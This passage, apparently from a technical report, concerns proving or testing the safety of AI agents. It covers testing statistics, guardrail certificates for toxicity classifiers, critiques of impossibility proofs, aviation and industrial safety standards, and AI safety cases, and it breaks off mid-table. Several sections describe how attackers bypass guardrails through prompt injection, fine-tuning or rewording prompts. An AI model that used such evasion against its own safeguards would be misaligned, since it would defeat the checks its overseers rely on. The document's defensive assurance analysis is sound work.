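The observer could start with a more favourable opinion. But Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants even odds of a million hours without failure must have believed in roughly those odds before the test, so the test would have added almost nothing.

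Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the returns diminish. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose by a factor of 11.7. Programmers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would want a new failure-free run afterwards.

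Another idea is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail on 1 request in 10,000, and they fail independently, then two or more fail together on only about 3 requests in 100 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low rates. Measuring how often two versions fail together would require the same impossibly long test. The assumption is also doubtful because some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, two language models that check the same refund may both misread an ambiguous sentence from Davis.

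Computers have become much faster since then, so simulated tests can be far longer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. But they point out that with longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the software that runs the tests and judges the results can be trusted.

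Detecting failures is a serious problem when testing agents. A shop could have a language model play 30 million customers, and with no failures the rule of three would bound the failure rate at 1 in 10 million. But something has to judge each conversation. If the judge misses 40% of wrongful refunds at random, the bound for $n$ conversations rises from $3/n$ to $5/n$, which is tolerable. If it misses every wrongful refund paid in store credit, the test gives no bound on those refunds.

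Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. They would surround an AI component with simpler guards that engineers understand thoroughly. The symbolic guardrails in earlier sections are based on the same reasoning.

### Two assumptions that agents often break

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, so the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An agent's environment changes often. The shop might test in spring, add a store-credit tool in June and switch to a new model in September. The spring trials would then be weak evidence of the agent's reliability in autumn.

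The trials must also be independent. If the shop generates 30,000 test conversations by varying the names and prices in 50 scripts, it may effectively have closer to 50 trials, which would raise the bound from 1 in 10,000 to about 6%.

The rule also assumes that nobody is looking for failures and repeating the ones they find. If one message in a million contains a wording that makes the adapter record a confirmation Davis never gave, a random test of 30,000 messages has a 97% chance of missing it.

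Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a lower bound on the losses from attackers. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a given use of the system comes from an attacker, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker then gets something forbidden past the guardrail, and $\lambda$ the least that such a success costs (here an amount of money, not a failure rate). Then

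$$\text{expected loss per use} \;\ge\; \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

If 1 request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, half of the attacks succeed and each successful attack costs the shop $500, the shop loses at least 25 cents per request, or $125 a day at 500 requests a day. A test on ordinary traffic doesn't measure how common attacks are, how often they succeed or how much they cost, so the shop could lose this much even if the guardrail's average error were tiny.

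Attackers do find such failures in learned guardrails. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports that prompt injection became a recurring cause of real incidents during 2025. It also reports that attackers who could fine-tune a model (train it further) bypassed the safeguards of Claude Haiku in 72% of cases and GPT-4o in 57%. Those models are old, and a shop's customers can't normally fine-tune its agent, so the percentages don't apply to the refund desk. The competition is more relevant because its attackers used prompts, which any customer can write. Its result also depends on how many attempts the attackers had, which a failure rate per ordinary request doesn't account for.

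### Certificates for a learned guardrail

A classifier that detects harmful text has no explicit rules for a proof to work with. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for a property of such classifiers that they could still prove. They trained three classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and examined how each handled toxic prompts.

Each classifier turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point $x$ in a space with many dimensions. The last layer then computes a score between 0 and 1,

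$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ now stands for a function that squeezes any number into that range and always rises when its input rises. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts known to be toxic, computed their points and drew a box around them. If every point in the box scores above the threshold, the last layer provably flags them all. A single calculation can check the infinitely many points in the box because the lowest score is always at a corner. For each coordinate, that corner is at the lower end of the box if the weight is positive and at the upper end if it is negative.

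All three classifiers failed the check, both with one large box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. In every case, the boxes included points that the classifier would pass as harmless.

A small example shows why this is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose there are only two coordinates, the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0 and the threshold is 0.5. Two toxic prompts lie at $(1,0)$ and $(3,4)$. For both, $w \cdot x$ is 2, which gives a score of 0.88, so the classifier correctly flags them. But the smallest box around them has another corner at $(1,4)$, where $w \cdot x$ is −2 and the score is only 0.12, so the box fails even though the classifier got both prompts right. Perhaps no text produces the point $(1,4)$, or only harmless text does. Kezins and colleagues can't turn a point back into text, so their method can't determine whether either is true.

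They did find real mistakes. Some of the 10,000 toxic prompts scored far below the threshold, as low as 0.002 for GPT-2 against a threshold of 0.37. Kezins and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unsafe points are not just a side effect of the boxes. But a box that contains a misclassified prompt is certain to fail, so for the single large boxes, running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have given the same result without any geometry.

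A successful certificate would also have had limits. Llama's large box contained only 23% of the toxic prompts held back for testing, so most new toxic prompts would have fallen outside the certified region. The check covers only the last layer, not the much larger network that turns text into points. An attacker could reword a toxic prompt until its point left the box, and the certificate would still be valid.

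The Llama classifier also illustrates the rule of three. It caught all 100 toxic prompts in a test, but that result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 3%, or 300 in 10,000. Even the 3% is optimistic, because the researchers had used the same 100 prompts to choose the classifier's threshold. In the larger set, the worst miss scored 0.003 against a threshold of 0.80.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted a smooth probability distribution to the toxic points and calculated how much of it each classifier would flag: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100%, but BERT then also flagged 59 of 100 harmless test prompts. These figures, which the researchers call probabilistic certificates, are closer to ordinary statistical estimates, because they depend on future toxic prompts resembling the sample, and an attacker will try to write prompts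 that differ from it.

### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, argues that the problem is permanent. When NIST announced the journal publication of his paper in June 2026, it described a proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer can list leaves some true statements unprovable.

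Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let $x$ be a prompt that the policy blocks, and let $T$ be the statement "every program that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". There are infinitely many blocked prompts and only finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits, so $T$ is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
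2. Suppose a checker could prove $T$ for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a case, and prints that $x$.
3. The search program has a fixed part plus the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. For large $n$ the whole program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits. But it outputs $x$, so $T$ is false after all.
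4. A sound checker can therefore never prove $T$ when $n$ is large, even though $T$ is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

This argument is correct as a result about how far a string can be compressed, which was Chaitin's subject, provided that the search program can list the blocked prompts. It doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the guardrail stops it, and the policy blocks every $x$ in the proof by definition.

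A simple counterexample confirms that the step fails. A guardrail whose only rule is to refuse every prompt is useless, but it is finite and no prompt can defeat it. A useful system can also be a counterexample, such as a kiosk that accepts only the inputs "1", "2" and "3".

The same gap is easier to see in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), which Vassilev's paper inspired. Hasan proves that beyond some complexity, no fixed formal system can prove statements of the form "$x$ complies with the policy, and no program shorter than $n$ bits outputs $x$". Hasan infers that some compliant cases are impossible to certify, but the second half of the statement is unprovable by itself, whatever the policy. Suppose Davis attaches a long note of random characters to her $54.04 refund request, and the policy limits refunds to $500. A guardrail can check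 that 54.04 is less than 500 even if nobody can prove that the note is incompressible.

Amer and colleagues prove a limit that does apply to guardrails. It resembles the impossibility result in *Pandora's Toolbox* but covers any policy on a model's outputs, not only a ban on dangerous programs. If a model can output any finite string, a guardrail can avoid both missed attacks and false alarms if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. If the policy is undecidable, builders must trade missed attacks against false alarms. But the theorem sets no minimum on the average error, so the guardrail could still be accurate in ordinary use.

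Vassilev's practical claim about chatbots may well still be right. People can disguise a harmful request in an enormous number of ways, and free-text filters have a poor record against determined attackers. That record, rather than Gödel's work, supports the claim.

### Does the theorem apply to tool calls?

Vassilev says the result covers guardrails such as approval workflows and policy engines. Vassilev also gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, where prompts have a maximum length. The proof of this version has two cases. In the first, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so $T$ is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't prove $T$, but a checker shouldn't be able to prove a false statement.

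The second case reuses the original argument, which requires a blocked item for which the shortest program that prints it is longer than the search program. A long prompt could qualify, but a refund call is unlikely to. It contains little more than an order number, some items and a payment method, so a short program can print it, while the search program has to include an entire proof checker.

The refund rule shows more directly why the theorem doesn't apply to such a guardrail. Its three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, and the guardrail should allow exactly one. No prompt can create another combination, so a programmer can check every case by hand.

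Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce any policy that consists of a list of forbidden actions, provided it sees every action before it happens and can stop it. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "this agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs. But a guardrail can enforce that limit by adding each proposed refund to the total so far and refusing any that would push the total over the limit.

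A clever prompt can still make the agent attempt a forbidden refund, which the guardrail blocks. It can also produce a harmful reply or mislead a language model in the adapter that decides whether Davis confirmed. Vassilev's pessimism is reasonable for those parts of the system, where the shop has to depend on testing.

### Making attacks unprofitable

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. NIST describes three elements: red teams (people who attack a system to improve it) who constantly search for new adversarial prompts, continuous updates to block what they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have.

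A guardrail is good enough against an attacker who wants money if exploiting it costs more than it yields. Suppose finding a wording that produces false confirmations takes $2,000 of effort, and each success brings in $54.04. The attacker needs 38 successes to make a profit. If the shop notices the pattern after ten, the attacker has collected $540.40 and lost about $1,460.

The calculation changes if a hundred shops use the same agent. Ten refunds from each would bring an attacker $54,040 for the same $2,000 of effort. Vassilev warns that once hackers exploit a weakness in one company's system, someone soon exploits the same weakness in another company's. A shop therefore can't judge its safety from its own refunds alone. The method also does little against attackers who want to cause harm and don't care about profit.

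Statistics can still help if the shop counts attackers instead of requests. Suppose 30 independent red teams each spend $2,000 worth of effort and all fail. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the next team of the same skill and budget has less than about a 10% chance of success. This bound is much weaker than 1 in 10,000, but it is more relevant. With only three failed attempts, the bound would be 63%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, class red-teaming as a weak form of assurance, which seems reasonable given how many failed attempts it takes to reach even a 10% bound.

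### When statistics are enough

A shop can rely on statistics alone if it can tolerate any failure rate that its trials haven't ruled out, if the trials used the current system on the kind of traffic it will face, if the shop can reliably recognise failures, and if nobody gains much by causing one. An agent that sorts incoming emails by topic could meet all these conditions. If it sends one email in a thousand to the wrong department, a clerk can forward the email. Customers also have no reason to search for wording that causes the mistake.

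The refund agent fails the last condition because it pays out money. The shop can make up for this by capping what an attacker can gain. Suppose the shop proves that the guardrail never refunds more than the customer paid and never refunds an order twice, and that the adapter reads prices and past refunds from the shop's own database. An attacker who fools the confirmation check every time can then collect at most the price of each order, once. The shop still has to test how often the check goes wrong for honest customers, and 30,000 trials may be plenty for that.

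## How do established safety fields decide how much proof to require?

A shop can decide how much evidence to require for a refund agent because it pays for most of the agent's mistakes, but aircraft makers and chemical plants must follow standards that grade each component by the harm its failure could cause. That grade, called the integrity level, determines how much evidence the builder must produce. These standards rely on formal proof less than one might expect, and the one for aircraft software never requires it, even for code whose failure could bring down the aircraft.

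### Aircraft software

Regulators in the United States and Europe judge aircraft software against DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, trace the document from its first version in 1982 to the current one, which a joint committee finished in 2011. It defines five software levels, based on the worst effect a malfunction could have on the aircraft. A fault in Level A software could cause the loss of the aircraft. Level E software can't affect safety, so it has no objectives to meet. According to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, the level comes from the engineering of the whole system, so programmers can't choose it. A company seeking approval must show that it has met every objective for its software's level.

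Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind each level. At Level D, the developer must show that the software's high-level requirements properly reflect the system's requirements, and that the finished code satisfies them. Level C adds the detailed requirements and software architecture between the high-level requirements and the code. Level B adds independence, meaning that people who didn't produce the work must do more of the checking.

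Higher levels also require more thorough tests. The refund rule, for example, has three conditions: ownership, confirmation and no earlier refund. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B, they must also produce both outcomes of each decision, which for this rule takes one approval and one refusal. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes one approval and three refusals that each fail a single condition. A solver would cover all eight possible combinations of the conditions, including the four that these tests leave out.

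DO-178C and its formal methods supplement permit formal methods at every level but don't require them at any. Under the previous version of the standard, formal methods counted only as an "alternate method", and the applicant had to persuade the authority that they deserved any credit, according to the slides *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011). RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets out how the objectives change when a developer uses formal methods. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* says the supplement greatly improved the prospects for such evidence, but NASA still expected developers to need more guidance and commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins.

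### Security products

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as smart cards and operating systems, has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A group of buyers, often government agencies, can set the level for a type of product in a document called a protection profile. Otherwise the vendor proposes a level for its own product. An independent laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body certifies the result.

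At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions. By EAL4, it also examines the design and some of the source code. EAL5 requires semiformal design descriptions, written in a restricted notation with defined meanings. EAL6 is the first level to require formal methods, and the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy. At EAL7, the developer must also write a formal specification and a formal high-level design, and prove that the two correspond.

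The laboratory also attacks the product, imitating an attacker whose skill rises from basic at EAL2 to high at EAL6 and EAL7. DO-178C has no such scale because it deals with accidental software failures. In this respect, the Common Criteria is the better model for an agent that reads messages from strangers.

However, the level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product and indicates little about how demanding the product's requirements were. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users. Similarly, a refund guardrail could in principle reach EAL7 for a policy that only requires the refund amount to be positive.

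### Industrial control

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that act when a plant or machine becomes dangerous, for example by closing a valve. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to individual safety functions, not to whole products. Each level has a band of permitted failure rates. If a function has to act less than once a year on average, the band limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, the band limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

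| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling depends on it. The plant's owner is responsible for choosing the level, usually with help from an engineering contractor. Companies such as TÜV and Exida certify products for use at a given level.

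Higher levels require more backup hardware and stricter rules for tools, programming and documentation. A developer can replace a technique the standard calls "recommended" with a comparable one without giving a reason, but has to justify leaving out one it calls "highly recommended". A table on hardware design that Lundteigen reproduces recommends formal methods from SIL 2 upwards, as one of six options of which the developer must choose at least one. The advice on software is stronger. *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, a slide about the standard's forerunner, IEC 1508, lists formal proofs as highly recommended for SIL 4 modules.

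Lundteigen also notes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit artificial intelligence. A trained model's specification is implicit in its training data, nobody can review its behaviour line by line, and it may act unpredictably. A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), explores how to use AI in safety functions, and work to turn it into a formal standard is under way. For now, a plant that follows IEC 61508 can't use a language model as the guardrail. It could in principle let an agent run the ordinary controls if a conventional safety function backs it up.

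### An agent that can open a valve

Suppose an agent controls the flow of gas into a tank. If it opens the inlet valve while the outlet is shut, the pressure rises and the tank may burst. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) offers several methods for choosing a SIL, some numerical and some qualitative. With invented figures, a numerical method would go like this:

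1. The engineers draw a boundary around the tank, its pipes and its valves, and treat the agent as the control system. They leave out all safety devices, because the aim is to find out which ones the tank needs.
2. A group of specialists looks for hazards by combining properties such as pressure and flow with guidewords such as "more", "reverse" and "early". "More pressure" leads them to the agent's mistake with the inlet valve.
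3. They estimate that the agent will make this mistake once every two years.
4. They decide that the tank may burst at most once in 10,000 years.
5. They divide the two frequencies to find how much the safety devices must reduce the risk:

$$\frac{1/2}{1/10{,}000} = 5{,}000.$$

6. They share out this factor. A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten supplies a factor of 10. The guardrail must supply the remaining 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 mistakes by the agent. That is a probability of 0.002, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

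Without the relief valve, the guardrail would have to supply the whole factor of 5,000, which would put it in SIL 3. A simple mechanical device can therefore lower the level of evidence the builder needs by one.

The limit of 0.002 applies to the whole safety function, from the pressure sensor through the decision program to the valve that shuts off the gas. Suppose the sensor, program and valve have failure probabilities of 0.0008, 0.0001 and 0.001, which add up to 0.0019. As with wrongful refunds, the program contributes the least, so testing the valve more often would probably help more than a perfect proof of the program.

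Step 6 multiplies probabilities, so it works only if the layers fail independently. If the agent and the guardrail read the same pressure sensor, a stuck sensor could cause the agent's mistake and prevent the guardrail from detecting it. The guardrail would then fail almost every time it was needed, even if the average figure of 0.002 were correct.

Lundteigen explains that in layers of protection analysis, a common method for this kind of calculation, a control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10 when the danger started somewhere else, and gets no credit when it caused the danger itself. By the same reasoning, training the agent to be more careful may lower the estimate in step 3, but the agent's judgement can't also count as a layer of protection against its own mistakes.

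Now suppose that the agent makes the mistake every week. The guardrail has to act more than once a year, so the hourly band applies. Any dangerous failure of the guardrail will soon coincide with a mistake by the agent. With the relief valve in place, the guardrail may fail dangerously at most once in 1,000 years, or

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000 \times 8{,}760} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7} \text{ times per hour},$$

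which is SIL 2 but very close to SIL 3. An agent that reads untrusted text may have no stable rate of mistakes at all, because an attacker could trigger one every hour. It seems safer to use the hourly band for such an agent, however well it behaved in trials.

### Do the levels measure anything?

A label such as "SIL 2" suggests that somebody has measured how often the function fails, which is roughly true for valves and sensors, because companies collect data on their failures, but usually not for software. In *The Use of Formal Methods*, Peter Ladkin points out that IEC 61508's software requirements mostly concern the development process, not properties of the finished program. He says nobody has reliably shown that following the process makes the program good, because the result also depends on how well people do the work.

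The standard's advice to use "formal methods" has the same problem. Ladkin imagines a summer intern who models a company's design in a proof assistant and proves that it meets the requirements. The company could arguably claim to have followed the advice, even if the intern misunderstood the requirements or the programmers later changed the design. Ladkin would replace the advice with specific demands. The developer would write unambiguous requirements, check them for contradictions and gaps, and then demonstrate that the design meets the requirements, the source code matches the design, the compiled code matches the source, and errors such as division by zero can't cause a dangerous failure. A guardrail proof that reached the compiled code would meet most of these demands.

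Defenders of the levels can reply that nobody has a better option, since testing can't confirm the lowest failure rates. But Lundteigen notes that the calculated failure probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and can rest on optimistic data, so the standard limits reliance on them by adding fixed rules, such as a minimum number of backup devices.

The best evidence for the process comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The industry achieved this mainly with code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal verification. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures that did occur to the requirements and the work that produced them. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in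 a single sensor that measures the wing's angle to the airflow.

This record shows that aviation's methods work in combination, but not which objectives matter or whether a software company would get the same results by completing the same paperwork. Aviation has experienced engineers, independent checkers and a slow, expensive approval process, while a shop may change its agent every week. The record also suggests that a perfect proof of the flight software would have prevented none of those accidents, unless attempting the proof had exposed the missing requirement.

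### Assurance cases

An assurance case, which many industries call a safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unlike a checklist of steps, it requires builders to explain why what they did is enough. Holloway and Graydon list its parts as claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions.

In a project for the US aviation regulator, researchers turned DO-178C into an assurance case to make its unstated reasoning explicit. They found that the document relies heavily on a separate safety process and on correct system requirements. They also struggled to tell why particular evidence was supposed to justify particular conclusions.

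Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe how safety cases spread after disasters. Britain's nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, following the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Regulators set goals, and companies could meet them in whatever way suited their equipment, but had to argue that they had done so. This suits fast-changing industries, where detailed rules soon go out of date.

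Safety cases can also become mere paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan pointed out. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

### How Assurance 2.0 treats doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby think the main dangers in an assurance case are complacency and the tendency to look only for supporting evidence. They designed their method, Assurance 2.0, to counter both.

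For the tank, the top claim is that the agent's mistakes will burst it at most once in 10,000 years. Three subclaims support this: the agent makes the mistake at most once every two years, the guardrail misses at most one mistake in 500, and the relief valve fails at most one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives the top claim only if the failures are independent. Assurance 2.0 makes such a condition explicit as a "side-claim", which needs its own support. The aim is an argument whose conclusion must be true if all the claims below it are true.

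Anyone can then attach a doubt to any part of the argument. Each doubt, called a defeater, is stated as a claim, such as "the agent and the guardrail read the same pressure sensor". The builder can refute it with further argument and evidence, such as an inspection that found two separate sensors. Otherwise, the builder must change the design or openly accept the doubt as a residual risk, which is allowed only if the risk is negligible. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers with the same doubt can find the answer.

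A finished argument should be "indefeasible", which means that its builders can't think of any new information that would change their judgement. This standard is high, but it depends on their imagination. They won't write a defeater about the shared sensor, for example, if none of them thinks of it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also recommend independent reviewers and counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe.

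Established safety fields separate what evidence measures from what people want to conclude from it. For example, the proof checker Lean may accept a theorem about a guardrail, but concluding that the guardrail never lets gas into a full tank also takes an argument about sensors, wiring and the meaning of the formal policy.

They also ask how strongly the evidence favours the useful claim over its opposite. One measure they suggest is

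$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)},$$

where $C$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence. Suppose a sound guardrail has a 99% chance of passing a set of tests. If the tests are so easy that an unsound one has a 90% chance, the ratio is 1.1 and its natural logarithm is about 0.1. Someone who started with even odds that the guardrail was sound should now be only 52% confident. If an unsound guardrail has only a 5% chance of passing, the ratio is 19.8, the logarithm is about 3, and confidence should rise to 95%. The test report might look the same in both cases.

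### Four questions for AI

Bloomfield and Rushby organise their advice on AI around four questions.

**What is the system?** The US aviation regulator certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular aircraft, because the hazards lie in the environment where the software operates. By the same reasoning, nobody can certify a guardrail as safe for agents in general. The system also includes the people around the guardrail, such as an operator who switches it off after too many false alarms, and the service that delivers its updates. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash as a warning about updates.

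How safe a system must be is partly a political question, because societies tolerate some risks more readily than others. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. A small harm can also become intolerable when millions of copies of an agent repeat it. Nuclear engineers define the worst case that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami, and plan separately for recovery from anything worse. For an agent, the worst case could be an attacker with a stated budget and level of access.

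**How does criticality affect development?** Builders need a different design to reach very low failure rates, because more effort with everyday methods won't get them there. Bloomfield and Rushby, for example, recommend putting simple guards around AI components. A guard works best when checking an action is easier than choosing it. Deciding when to fill the tank may take judgement, but a guard needs only one comparison to stop it being filled above a certain pressure.

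Bloomfield and Rushby are cautious about guaranteed safe AI, the framework that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They say it explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in traditional safety engineering. It leaves out the steps they consider most important and most prone to failure: searching for hazards, checking that the safety requirements deal with all of them, and making the overall assurance case. A Lean proof about the valve guardrail has the same gap, because it begins after somebody has decided which hazards to prevent.

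**How much should we trust it?** An assurance case should deliver two judgements: how safe the system is, and how confident we can be in that assessment. The second can matter more than the first. Suppose the builder is 95% confident that the valve guardrail fails at most once in 500 times. If the builder is wrong, we know nothing about the guardrail and have to assume that it always fails. The overall probability of failure could then be as high as

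$$0.95 \times 0.002 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 0.052,$$

or about one in 19, which is 26 times the limit. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how wrong the assessment could be. If a simpler argument establishes beyond serious doubt that the guardrail fails at most once in 100 times, the bound becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.002 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0024.$$

This still slightly exceeds the limit, but the second argument helped far more than improving the 0.002 further would have.

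The confidence required also depends on whether a bad decision can be caught and reversed in time. A shop that tries a refund agent for a week can notice the agent's mistakes and withdraw it, while the owner of the tank may not discover a bad decision until the tank has burst.

### The dispute over AI developers' safety cases

AI companies have begun to borrow the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a general-purpose model. Its goal is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million a year. It argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, because experts have identified the dangerous capabilities and evaluations show that the model lacks them. The paper presents this case as an illustration and doesn't claim that it would be sufficient.

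Habli and colleagues object that such cases assess a model apart from the settings where people will use it. They propose a "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument. It weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical claims to the social setting, and uses established practices such as searching for hazards. A case for a general-purpose model then becomes part of a larger case for the system that contains it.

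*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not simply because nothing went wrong in the final tests. Safety cases for AI, by contrast, mostly begin after training and argue that tests found nothing dangerous. In one published safety case, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The paper adds that developers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other industries, but that this justification fails if developers leave out the methods those industries use.

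The criticism about timing applies more to the published examples than to the general proposal. Buhl and colleagues mention that some industries write a safety case before development and keep updating it, and that AI developers could use one to decide whether to start training a model, though they chose deployment as their main example. The complaint about the missing argument is harder to answer, because a reader can't judge whether a set of tests is adequate without knowing what the tests were supposed to rule out.

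Feakins and colleagues also compare SILs with the levels that AI companies set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Both require stricter safeguards when the danger is greater, but industry standards usually define SILs, while companies commit to the AI levels voluntarily. Shared standards would make companies easier to compare, although Ladkin's objection about process would apply to them too.

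Some AI researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues cite Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. But safety cases in older industries haven't always done this, as the Nimrod review showed.

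A model's developer also can't follow the older methods in full, because it doesn't know every way customers will use the model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and assign the search for hazards to the companies that build applications. For the tank, the model's developer could supply evidence of how often the model ignores instructions. The plant's owner would have to write the rest of the case, including claims about the pressure sensors and the relief valve.

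## Which level of proof suits which kind of agent work?

The right level of proof for an agent depends on how severe a failure could be and on whether a computer can check the safety requirement. Safety standards for aircraft and chemical plants set the required evidence mainly by severity. But an agent that advises a surgeon and an agent that opens a gas valve could each kill someone, and a proof would help far more with the valve, because a computer can check a rule like "keep the inlet shut above this pressure" but not one like "give good advice".

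### Seven criteria

How much assurance an agent needs depends partly on how severe the harm could be and partly on whether anyone can undo it. A shop can cancel a mistaken store credit, but it can't take back a customer's home address once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. The number of actions also matters, because an agent repeats its mistakes quickly. Hong and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report of an AI blunder in which attackers hit more than 34,000 Instagram accounts. An agent that faces an adversary needs still more assurance, because the adversary will repeat whatever works.

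Three more criteria determine how much of that assurance a proof can supply. Someone must be able to state the rule exactly, and the guardrail must be able to observe the facts the rule depends on. Refusing to act must also be safe, because a guardrail proof covers only the actions the guardrail allows. Mei Davis can wait a day for her $54.04 if the order database is down, but a patient in shock can't wait for adrenaline. In the hospital, someone would also have to show that certain actions happen in time, which depends on the agent, the network and every device along the way.

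### How many rules can code enforce?

Hong and colleagues searched papers from January 2022 to March 2026 for benchmarks that measure agent safety, and examined how precisely the 80 they found state their rules. In 49 of them (61%), the agent receives no safety or security rules at all. In one, the agent is supposed to refuse to forge a passport, although nobody has told it that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 (24%) give only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven state rules precise enough to check. Five of the seven have rules that apply across all tasks, and all five are for agents with a defined job, such as handling airline bookings. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules.

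These figures describe what researchers chose to test, and companies may write better rules for their own agents. But vague rules are hard to repair afterwards. The team planned to reconstruct exact policies for 20 more benchmarks but gave up because the expected answers conflicted. In a sales benchmark, the agent was supposed to refuse a question about a potential customer on privacy grounds in one task and answer a nearly identical question in another.

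The researchers then judged whether ordinary code could enforce each requirement in three policies. MedAgentBench, which tests assistants for medical records, had no safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one, partly through an automated hazard analysis.

| Benchmark | Kind of agent | Requirements that code could enforce |
|---|---|---:|
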